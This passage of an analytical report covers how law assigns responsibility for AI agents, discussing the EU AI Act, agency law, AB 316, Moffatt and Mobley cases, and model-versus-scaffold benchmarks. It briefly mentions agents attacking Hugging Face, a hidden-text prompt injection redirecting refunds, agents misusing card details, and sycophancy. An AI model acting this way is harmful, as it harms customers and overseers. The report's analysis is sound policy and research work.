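According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the July 2026 amendments to the Act require the original provider to give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one.

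Combined with the draft guidelines, this exception leaves little of the duty to help companies that repurpose a system:

- If the vendor markets a general agent and excludes nothing, the agent is high-risk from the start. The vendor is then the provider and the airline is only a deployer.
- If the vendor clearly rules out high-risk adaptation, an airline that goes ahead anyway becomes the provider and gets no help.
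- If the vendor sells an agent for refunds only and says nothing about adapting it, the airline becomes the provider and the vendor must help.

A well-advised vendor will avoid the last position by adding a sentence to its documentation that forbids the use. This is fair to the vendor, which should not have to support a use it has forbidden, but it leaves the job applicants dependent on an assessment by the company that knows least about the system.

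The airline would become the provider of the system but not of the model. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a model provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, which few airlines will do.

### Agents from several companies

Many products contain several agents, which makes the boundaries of the agent less clear. Nannini and colleagues describe a coordinating agent that delegates to three specialists, and they count either one AI system or four, depending on whether anyone sells the specialists separately. The Commission's draft closes the most obvious loophole by stating that "split architectures are assessed as a whole". If one agent extracts each applicant's work history, another scores it and a third drafts the rejections, the provider cannot argue that none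 of them selects candidates. Slaughter and May replies that this still does not establish where a system begins and ends. At the extreme, every program connected to the internet could be part of a single system.

Agents under separate control are a harder case. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila, Nugteren argues that the Act assumes each provider can assess the risks within its own control, and that this assumption fails when agents from different companies interact.

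For example, the airline's agent approves a €400 refund that will take a day to arrive. The customer's own assistant finds no refund in the account and disputes the ticket charge with the card company, whose agent returns €400. The customer ends up with €800. Each agent acted sensibly on the information it had, and no company's records show the whole sequence. The Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to analyse how their systems interact with other AI systems, and probably none of these three systems is high-risk.

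Nugteren's evidence that such problems are serious is mixed. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found that Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. Nugteren attributes this solely to interaction, but a large part of the explanation is that a person deliberately divides the harmful job between the two models. The 2010 "flash crash" is a better precedent. One sell order set off reactions among automated trading programs that briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, although by Nugteren's account no individual program malfunctioned.

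Tracing a failure afterwards is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI could find the cause of failures in groups of agents. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the responsible step in only 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases. Both the AI and the experts had the complete logs, whereas the airline would have only its own. Official reporting divides the evidence further, because providers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report them to national authorities.

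The Future Society argues that autonomous action, tool use and coordination among agents may justify adding agents to the high-risk list in Annex III, which the Commission can extend. Yousefi and colleagues propose a "Risk Jump", under which a sufficiently autonomous system would be high-risk in any field. Nugteren would also consider how far an agent acts without a prompt and how sensitive its tools are, since an agent that queries a search engine is very different from one with access to bank accounts.

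Either change would oblige more providers to analyse interactions, but neither would give them access to each other's records. The airline, the assistant's maker and the card company could each file an accurate analysis that missed the double refund. Nugteren's proposal to divide responsibility according to what each company can see is more promising. Model developers would document how their models behave with other agents and state where they had not tested this, while system providers and deployers would test in their own settings. According to Gardhouse and Oueslati in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges risks from interaction but does not explain what reducing them requires or whether model developers are responsible for them.

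### Dividing the duties by contract

Companies have long divided responsibilities in complicated supply chains, and a defender of the Act can reply that they can do the same with agents. This is persuasive for the refund agent. The model's developer could document how often the model repeats a payment after a timeout. The builder could promise to attach an idempotency key to every payment, and the airline could agree to set a cap and keep logs. If all three companies signed such contracts, they would have little need to decide which part was the agent.

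Contracts have less effect on duties under the Act itself. The Commission's draft mentions reallocating those duties by contract only where a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, and Slaughter and May asks what such an allocation would look like. Bargaining power also matters. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software suppliers in the United States have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users.

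Documentation also has limits, because a model's developer cannot describe how the model will behave in a scaffold that nobody has built yet. Even the scaffold's builder can test only a sample of the paths an agent might take. Nannini and colleagues calculate that an agent with *k* tools can take up to *k*<sup>*n*</sup> different paths through a task of *n* steps, or up to a million with ten tools and six steps.

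Suppliers of tools, such as the payment service, are usually neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. The provider of a high-risk system must have written agreements with them, but some agents find new tools while they work, so the provider cannot sign agreements with those suppliers in advance. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, but these would not solve the problem. The provider can solve it by limiting the scaffold to tools whose suppliers have signed. This makes the agent less flexible, but a provider that cannot name its suppliers would already struggle to show that a high-risk system complies.

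The airline still has no contract with the maker of the customer's assistant, and it could not realistically negotiate one with every such company. Card networks have dealt with a similar problem by requiring every bank to accept common dispute rules before joining, and operators of agent communication protocols could set terms in the same way. Such rules would need something like the verifiable identifiers and structured logs that Nugteren recommends. Without them, the airline might not be able to find out whose assistant had disputed the charge.

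## Agency law, the autonomy defence and AI as a legal actor

Contracts and network rules can divide the cost of the duplicate refunds without naming an agent, because only companies are parties to them. Many lawyers think the rest of the law should work in much the same way. In their view, only people and organisations answer for harm, so a court that knew exactly which part of the software acted would still not know who pays. More radically, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting legal duties on AI agents themselves, but it does not settle which part of an agent would owe those duties.

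### Why software cannot be an agent at common law

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, agency arises when a principal and an agent both consent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, as the law firm FKKS explains. The refund agent acts on the airline's behalf and is more or less under its control, but it cannot consent, and nobody could hold it to the words "I accept the role" if its model generated them.

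Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland concludes that AI systems are not legal agents in Britain, Australia or the United States, according to Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). AI systems have no legal personality, so they can't give legal assent, hold property, owe a duty of loyalty or bear responsibility. McCullagh therefore treats "AI agent" as a label for what the technology does, not as a legal description. The Restatement's commentary similarly describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in unexpected ways.

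Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) reports that Jason Allen and Florian Gamper also insist that liability must attach to natural or legal persons, but reject the idea that AI systems are "mere tools". They would vary the type of liability according to how transparent, supervised and predictable a system is. A predictable refund agent supervised by employees might call for ordinary liability for carelessness, while an opaque, unsupervised one might call for strict liability, under which the airline pays even if it took care. On this approach, a system's autonomy affects how strictly the law treats the people behind it, but doesn't shift liability from them to the system.

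Software is not a legal agent, which affects who bears the loss when it makes an unauthorised promise. Suppose an airline authorises a human clerk to offer up to €400, and the clerk promises a customer €900. If the customer reasonably believed that the clerk had the authority, the airline must pay. If not, the promise does not bind the airline, but the customer can usually sue the clerk for claiming authority the clerk lacked. When software makes the same promise, there is no clerk to sue, so either the customer or the airline bears the loss.

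FKKS expects courts to borrow the categories of agency law anyway, and to ask whether the company that deployed the software had authorised what it did. Permission settings could be evidence of express authority. Regularly letting the software perform a task could imply authority, and putting the software on the company's website may create apparent authority. A company that knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act may have ratified it. Most of this evidence comes from the deployed system, not from the model or the scaffold.

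### Electronic agents

Legislators dealt with a simpler version of the problem around 2000. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, and the federal E-SIGN Act both use the term "electronic agent" for a program or other automated tool that a person uses to start or respond to a transaction without human review. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew its terms. The federal law only requires that the program's action be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The program is not a party to the contract, so it doesn't need legal personality and doesn't have to consent.

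The phrase "without review" gives another definition of autonomy. If a clerk must approve each settlement, the refund software arguably stops being an electronic agent for that step. The airline is still bound, because the clerk's click then expresses the airline's agreement.

These laws would hold the airline to a €400 settlement that its software offered and a customer accepted. They help less with the duplicate refunds, because the airline's claim against the customer is for money paid by mistake, and its claims against its suppliers depend on contract and fault.

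Attribution is harder when the customer has an assistant too. FKKS considers it unsettled whether a consumer has agreed to terms of use that only the consumer's software "saw". A user's authority may also not be enough to give the software a right to access a website. In March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged into Amazon accounts at the users' direction. The court found that Amazon would probably succeed under computer-access law because Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's. The case has since gone to a federal appeals court. Under this reasoning, a traveller's assistant could have full authority to claim €400 but no right to access the airline's website.

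### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who needed to attend a grandmother's funeral, to book at full fare and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its rules required the request before the flight. It argued to a tribunal that Moffatt should have followed a link in the chatbot's reply to the correct policy, and that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal summarised the liability argument as suggesting that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A press report quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) attributes that phrase to the airline itself.

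In February 2024 the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages, interest and fees. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that it made no difference whether information came from a static web page or a chatbot.

The dispute ended there, and the decision does not bind other courts. It is still a good example of a tribunal deciding who was responsible without a theory of agency. The tribunal did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or how it worked, because the airline had put it on its own website and a customer had relied on it. If Air Canada had then sued a supplier, it would have mattered who built the chatbot and how it worked.

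### California's bar on the autonomy defence

California has ruled out arguments like Air Canada's by statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The three verbs cover the model's developer, the scaffold's builder and a business such as Air Canada that uses the system, so the legislature did not need to decide which part of an agent acts. It also did not need to define "autonomously", because the bar applies whether an employee approved every step or no one supervised the system.

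The bill's critics worried about what else it might exclude. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would refuse all evidence about an AI system, including evidence of causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Senate then added a clause to preserve these arguments, according to the California Legislature's final analysis. Suppose the airline sues the scaffold's builder in California over the €1,600:

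| The builder's argument | Under AB 316 |
| --- | --- |
| The AI chose to pay again, so nobody else is responsible | Barred |
| The payment service's delay caused the duplicates | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have predicted that the model would retry after this error | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The airline set no cap | Allowed, as evidence of the airline's fault |
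| The model's developer trained it to persist after errors | Allowed, as evidence of another company's fault |

AB 316 bars builders from arguing that the AI is to blame for a harm, but they can still use most of the same evidence to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. For example, a builder's expert can testify for this purpose that the model behaved in a way nobody expected.

If each defendant paid only its own share and a jury put 60% of the fault on the AI, the airline could not collect €960 of its €1,600, because the AI has no money. AB 316 allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". A defendant might argue that an AI agent is an "entity", but that reading would bring back the defence that the statute abolishes.

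AB 316 does not make anyone liable. The Senate committee stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. It knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence. If no company was careless and no stricter rule applies, the airline may recover nothing. Since October 2026, a narrower Connecticut rule has stopped employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

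Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, objects that AB 316 assumes a single agent. When software from three companies interacts, she writes, the statute does not specify which company loses the defence. The text seems clear enough on that point, since every company that developed, modified or used the AI loses it. Her concern about proof is stronger, because a plaintiff who wants several companies to share the loss has to show what each contributed, and few systems record what passed between their agents. Like Nugteren, she recommends logs and verifiable identities for agents. She also raises the possibility of presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. Of these measures, the presumption would help the injured person most, because it works even when the logs are missing.

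### Attackers and agents without owners

Holding only persons responsible works less well when the person at fault is an outsider, as when an attacker hijacks an AI system in McCullagh's example. Developers and deployers are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct, such as poor security, contributed to the risk, and a court may decide that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. If a customer hid text in a message that made the refund agent pay someone else's claim to the wrong account, the victim might have to prove that the airline's defences were inadequate. AB 316 would not help the victim, because the airline would be blaming the attacker, not the AI. McCullagh thinks this gap justifies considering strict liability by statute or compulsory insurance.

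*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how researchers at Harvard use medieval English animal law to sort AI systems by the risk they pose and whether somebody can answer for them. A low-risk chatbot with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, and a hospital's triage system is like a pit bull, whose owner needs closer regulation. Freely copied models that pose little risk are foxes, which the law tolerates. Dangerous systems that nobody controls are wolves. Farrar treats the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 as a version of the wolf, but they fit better as an escaped pit bull, because everyone knew whose they were. A true wolf would be an agent that paid for its own servers and had no traceable owner. If only persons could be held liable, its victim would have nobody to sue.

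### What "agent" means in *Mobley v. Workday*

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent is the software firm Workday, not its AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Mobley alleges employers using Workday's hiring platform rejected him more than 100 times, often within minutes of his applying.

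Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to it the job of screening out applicants. FKKS describes the court as reasoning that Workday's "AI tools" could function as the employer's agent, which blurs the distinction between the company and its software. Only the company can agree to act for an employer or pay damages.

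The theory still depends partly on what the software does. Lin relied on the allegation that the software did more than mechanically apply the employers' own criteria. If an airline bought a keyword filter and chose every keyword itself, the vendor would probably not be the airline's agent. The AI Act draws a similar line between software that infers and software that follows rules written by people, but in *Mobley* the distinction helps to establish what one company delegated to another.

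No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective action over age discrimination. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law and a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a sign of disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies wrongdoing, and on November 10, 2026, it asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse broader class actions that could cover millions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

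Workday's latest arguments come close to treating the deployed system as the agent. The company points out that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It concludes that a court could judge agency only job by job. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from the nearly 500 that had not.

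These are one side's claims, but the point about configuration is partly persuasive. An employer that never switched a feature on delegated nothing to it. But a common design could have disadvantaged the same groups at every employer that did switch it on, whatever the local settings. That pattern would be much harder to prove in individual suits.

If a court applied Lin's theory to an American version of the airline's hiring agent, the company that built and sold it could be the airline's agent, provided the airline had handed over the screening. The model's developer would be a less likely defendant because, although the model may do most of the ranking, the airline may never have dealt with the developer or delegated anything to it.

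### Wrongs that require intent

Some wrongs depend on what a person knew or intended, and when an AI agent acts, perhaps nobody had the required knowledge or intent. Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that the law limits compensation to €250 when the airline owes €400, and no employee has read the message. Fraud normally requires a person who knew that the statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

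In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin warn that rules of this kind could give companies immunity for using AI. They propose holding AI agents to objective standards of conduct instead. A court could presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions, or ask whether the conduct met a standard of reasonable care. Liability would fall on the people and companies that design, deploy and use the software. Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should owe a lower duty of care for replacing a human agent with an AI one.

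The airline would then be liable for the €250 statement if a careful claims clerk would not have made it. *Moffatt* was already decided on roughly this basis, because negligent misrepresentation requires carelessness rather than a guilty mind. The proposal would change more in areas such as criminal law, where conviction often depends on intent.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep intent but interpret it functionally. They argue that courts have always inferred or imputed intent for practical purposes, and they list factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional under a particular doctrine. They conclude that attributing that conduct to a person or company serves the practical purposes of legal personhood for AI without granting it.

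An objective standard also needs a comparison. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report a concern that the reasonable human is too low a standard for software that can outperform people. One suggestion is that an AI behaves unreasonably if it causes injury at a higher rate than all humans and AIs doing the same work combined. Poor products already in use would then make the standard easier for new ones to meet. Suppose clerks, a stronger model and a weaker model each handle a third of the payments whose confirmations were lost. The clerks duplicate 2% of them, and the models duplicate 0.5% and 18%, the rates that Li measured. The combined rate is about 6.8%, so the weaker model fails. A new model with a rate of 6% would pass, even though it duplicates payments three times as often as the clerks.

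### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues think the law should also address the AI agent directly. They want agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them, especially in government, where immunities often block lawsuits after the fact. They mainly have in mind agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, but they consider that definition too demanding for a statute and leave the legal definition open.

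O'Keefe and colleagues propose making such an agent a "legal actor". An entity is a legal actor if the law attributes actions to the entity itself and imposes duties on it, whether or not it has rights. They point out that the law already separates rights from duties, because it protects young children and even corpses without expecting them to obey it. The precedent they find for duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model.

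They treat AI differently from other tools because an AI agent can reason about the law and change its behaviour accordingly. We blame the stabber and not the knife, they write, but if a knife could detect an imminent murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares AI agents to certain entities that Spanish law recognises even though they lack legal personality. An unsettled inheritance, for example, can owe tax under Spanish law. The analogy is limited because an inheritance has assets to pay the tax with, and an AI agent has none.

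A simpler option would be to say that an AI "broke the law" whenever a human doing the same thing would have broken it. California's SB 53 already does this for conduct that would be murder or theft if a human had committed it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the "Fictive Approach" and argues that it will become hard to apply. An agent might copy itself, delegate to the copies and deal with hundreds of people at once, and a jury could not easily imagine a human doing that. The approach also cannot work for laws written only for AI, because no human could break them.

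The Institute's other argument rests on *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. The doctrine applies only if the employee breached a legal duty. If the refund agent had a duty of its own, a court could make the airline pay for a breach without finding the airline itself at fault. That would help victims, but a legislature could get the same result by making the airline strictly liable.

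### Which part would owe the duty

A duty has to belong to something a court can identify. Suppose the airline writes an unlawful rule into the agent's standing instructions, requiring it to reject every first claim above €250 whatever the facts. An agent with a duty to follow the law should refuse to apply that rule.

| Possible bearer of the duty | Why it fits | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
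| The model | Its training largely determines whether it tends to refuse unlawful instructions | Other companies use the same weights and never gave the instruction |
| The instance or thread working on one claim | The instruction and the customer's facts meet there | It ends with the claim, so a court would have nothing left to correct |
| The deployed system | It carries out the rejection, and it lasts from one claim to the next | The airline can change it at any time, so its duty is hard to separate from the airline's |

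The choice also affects the number of breaches. If the agent rejects 1,000 valid claims, the model might have broken the law once, by being disposed to obey such rules, or 1,000 threads might have broken it once each. The Institute acknowledges that courts may need new doctrines to decide when several instances of a model count as the same actor. Dividing the work among sub-agents makes this harder. If one sorts claims by amount and another sends rejections to everyone on a list, neither may have enough information to recognise that the rejections are illegal.

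The deployed system probably fits O'Keefe and colleagues' idea of a legal actor best, because their definition requires something that acts, and a model alone does not act. But they would impose the duty because AI agents can reason about law, and that ability comes mainly from the model. A regulator that wanted agents to refuse unlawful orders would therefore have to test whether the model tends to refuse them, then check that the scaffold and the airline's settings did not override that tendency. It could require companies to do both without deciding who the legal actor is.

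### Whether the duty would shield companies

A company could claim that the duty, and therefore the blame, belonged to the new legal actor. Critics at the workshop repeatedly called the proposal obfuscatory because it might draw attention away from developers.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a duty on the agent would add to the duties of developers and principals, who would have their own obligation to ensure that their agents follow the law. Victims could still sue them. They also argue that calling the agent an actor more accurately describes what these companies do, because they create and direct something that can break the law. Without duties on the agent, a company could replace a human employee who must obey the law with an AI agent that has no obligations.

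The reply describes the proposal accurately, and legislators can write it into a statute. The AI AGENT Act, for example, would place duties on both the software and its provider, and a clause like AB 316's would make the point explicit. But in the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues also write that an AI might use criminal means to carry out an innocent command, and that it could then be unjust to hold the principal "fully responsible". A company would want to use the agent as a shield in exactly this case. If the company pays less and the agent can't pay, the victim bears the rest of the loss.

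Other workshop participants thought the proposal gave AI too few rights. A fair trial of whether an agent had broken its duty might require a right to a lawyer and a right to appeal, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some rights may be necessary. If the airline chose and paid the agent's lawyer, it would have an interest in a defence that cleared the airline and blamed the agent.

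## What evaluations show about models and scaffolds

Researchers run one model in several scaffolds, and several models in one scaffold, to find out whether a model's behaviour carries over from one company's software to another's. The results also bear on whether agency comes mainly from the model or from the scaffold, since supporters of each view expect the component they favour to account for most of the difference in behaviour.

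### A worked example

Suppose evaluators run two models, A and B, in two scaffolds, S and T, and count how often each model-scaffold pair settles refund claims correctly. The figures are invented.

| | Scaffold S | Scaffold T | Gain from changing the scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Model B | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Gain from changing the model | 20 points | 35 points | |

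An airline that moves from model A in scaffold S to model B in scaffold T gains 50 points. The new model adds 20 points if the airline changes it first and 35 if it changes it second, an average of 27.5. The new scaffold adds 15 points if changed first and 30 if changed second, an average of 22.5.

Neither order is more correct than the other. The better model alone adds 20 points and the better scaffold alone adds 15. The airline gets the remaining 15 points only by having both. Statisticians call this an interaction (80 − 50 − 45 + 30 = 15), and it can't be attributed to either part alone. Averaging the two orders assigns half of it to each part, but that split is only a convention. If the suppliers of B and T disputed a bonus for the improvement, each could choose a valid calculation that favoured its own product.

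The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Scaffold T multiplies model A's success rate by 1.5 and model B's by 1.6, so the model and scaffold hardly interact when the gains are compared as ratios.

Researchers often report shares of variance instead. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and scaffolds on medical tasks, defines the "harness share" as (*SS*<sub>H</sub> + *SS*<sub>MH</sub>) / *SS*<sub>T</sub>, where *SS*<sub>H</sub> is the sum of squares for the scaffold, *SS*<sub>MH</sub> is that for the interaction between model and scaffold, and *SS*<sub>T</sub> is the total. In the refund example, ignoring variation between repeated runs, the model accounts for 57% of the variance, the scaffold for 38% and the interaction for 4%, even though the interaction made up 15 of the airline's 50 points. Squaring shrinks small deviations relative to large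 ones, so a low percentage is a poor reason to ignore an interaction.

### Early tests with large scaffold effects

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, concludes that scaffolds matter as much as models. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that scores models on how many of 500 bugs from real software projects they fix. Claude 3.7 rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold, and GPT-4o rose from 23% to 33.2% when it moved from one research scaffold to another. DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. The R1 comparison is weaker evidence because different organisations ran the two tests, and because Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call Epoch AI's tools at all.

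A later post, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, reports that switching scaffolds on the same benchmark changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026. But Epoch AI changed the test environment and the limits on text at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to the scaffold alone.

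*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Scaffolds built for a particular task usually outperformed a general-purpose one, doing better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing the results of scientific papers and 11 of 12 on fixing bugs. On a web-browsing benchmark, the best scaffold depended on the model, with Claude models doing better in BrowserUse and OpenAI's models doing better in SeeAct.

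The same paper illustrates the effect on cost with two browsing agents whose accuracy differed by only two percentage points. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 to test, and Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577. The agents differ in both model and scaffold, so the example doesn't show how much of the cost difference comes from each.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data and concluded that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. Their method may favour scaffolds, because better models tend to cost more and holding price constant removes some of the models' advantage. Most of the scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy benchmark, although Gundlach and colleagues tried to correct for this.

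A scaffold can also inflate a score by showing the model material from the test. Kapoor and colleagues ran an airline customer-service benchmark with a scaffold that put worked examples in the prompt. After the runs, they discovered that some of the examples came from the benchmark itself, and they discarded the results.

### Scaffolds in everyday use

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for these commercial coding tools over two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, although the results above suggest that such heavily engineered tools should do much better than a plain loop. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and normally uses those two scaffolds, compared time horizons, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. It then resampled its results many times to see how often each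 scaffold came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The commercial tools may have been at a disadvantage because they were designed for users who check on the work, and METR's tests had no user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, as if a user were present. METR also describes its own connections to the two tools as rough.

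In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points. A difference of 8 points is hard to interpret because the same agent can score differently on the same tasks from one day to the next. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) cite an experiment in which the scores from ten runs of one unchanged agent varied by up to 6 points.

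Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the variation between identical runs. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest bugs in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same agent. They also tested four of the models on a larger set of 445 bugs and could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons.

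The exceptions went in opposite directions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. The model's longer responses hit an output limit, and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard bugs. Testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about OpenCode in general.

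The largest of the recent comparisons covers everyday errands, such as choosing a restaurant or a clinic appointment. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, ran twelve models in five scaffolds on 100 tasks, for a total of 53,100 runs. The models' average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, while the scaffolds' averages ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. The averages conceal large differences for particular models:

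| Model | In Claude Code | In Pi | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.4% | 65.3% | +9.9 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 63.0% | 61.0% | −2.0 points |
| Muse Wonder Full | 38.1% | 56.0% | +17.9 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 39.2% | 34.7% | −4.5 points |

Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points in Claude Code but loses to it by 4.3 points in Pi. *When Agents Fail* (2026) likewise reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark.

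Some of these gaps come from the scoring. An agent passes a ShellBench task only if it meets every criterion, and many tasks require it to name the files it relied on. In the restaurant task, agents chose the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152, and 331 attempts failed solely because the answer did not name its sources. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason alone in eight of nine attempts in Codex and in one of nine in OpenClaw, although the two agents were about equally useful to someone who only wanted a restaurant.

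(The corresponding author works for the OpenClaw Foundation, and OpenClaw came first among the scaffolds, by a hundredth of a point. Since the main finding is that the choice of scaffold makes little difference on average, the conflict of interest is not very worrying.)

Other recent results mostly agree. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares eight models and four scaffolds and finds that the range of model effects is 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects. The main exception is Claw-SWE-Bench, where changing the scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and changing the model shifted them by 29.4, according to *Doc2Harness* (2026). Liu and Han offer a partial explanation. One of the scaffolds in Claw-SWE-Bench scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so the study partly measured how well each scaffold was connected.

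### What the comparisons leave out

The newer studies are evidence that, for most models, one competent scaffold works about as well as another. They do not show that scaffolds hardly matter, because they compare working products, all of which give the model a loop and tools. None of them tests a model without a scaffold, and any such model would score zero on refunds. The results are therefore compatible with the view that a model cannot act without a scaffold.

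How much the model matters also depends on which models are compared. ShellBench includes some weak models, which widens the range of scores. Its three best models differ by 1.1 points on average, while each model's scores vary by 5 to 12 points across scaffolds. A company that has narrowed its choice to those three should probably spend more time on the scaffold.

How well a model appears to suit a scaffold depends partly on which other models are in the test. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tests ten models in seven scaffolds and calculates how much better or worse each pair does than the averages for its model and scaffold would predict. GLM-5.3-Flash did 4.6 points better than predicted in a scaffold called Goose. Leaving another model, Qwen3.8, out of the calculation reduced this to 1.9 points, although GLM-5.3-Flash's runs were unchanged.

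Epoch AI believes that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. *Harness-Bench* supports this on a lenient measure of success, where weaker models' scores varied more between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73 between a model's average score and its variation). The relationship disappeared when only full credit counted (+0.16).

Training can also make a model depend on a scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the original models varied far less. In such cases the new scaffold lowers the score, but the model's sensitivity to the change comes from its weights. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic gains from developing Claude and Claude Code together, but ShellBench results offer little support for this. Only one of the three Claude models tested, Sonnet 5.5,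 did best in Claude Code. Kimi K3.1 Pro and both DeepSeek models also did best there, and all three GPT models did worst there.

### Safety behaviour

Success rates capture little about how an agent behaves. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card number while attempting the task. They used another AI system to search the records of their runs and found that agents had booked flights with the wrong card.

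*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) directly measured how scaffolds affect safety. It put the same questions to six models, on their own and in three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. The questions tested for social bias, false beliefs, needless refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to think.

| Condition | How it works | Safe answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
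| Model alone | One call to the model | 75.9% |
| ReAct | A loop with simple tools, such as a calculator | 75.1% |
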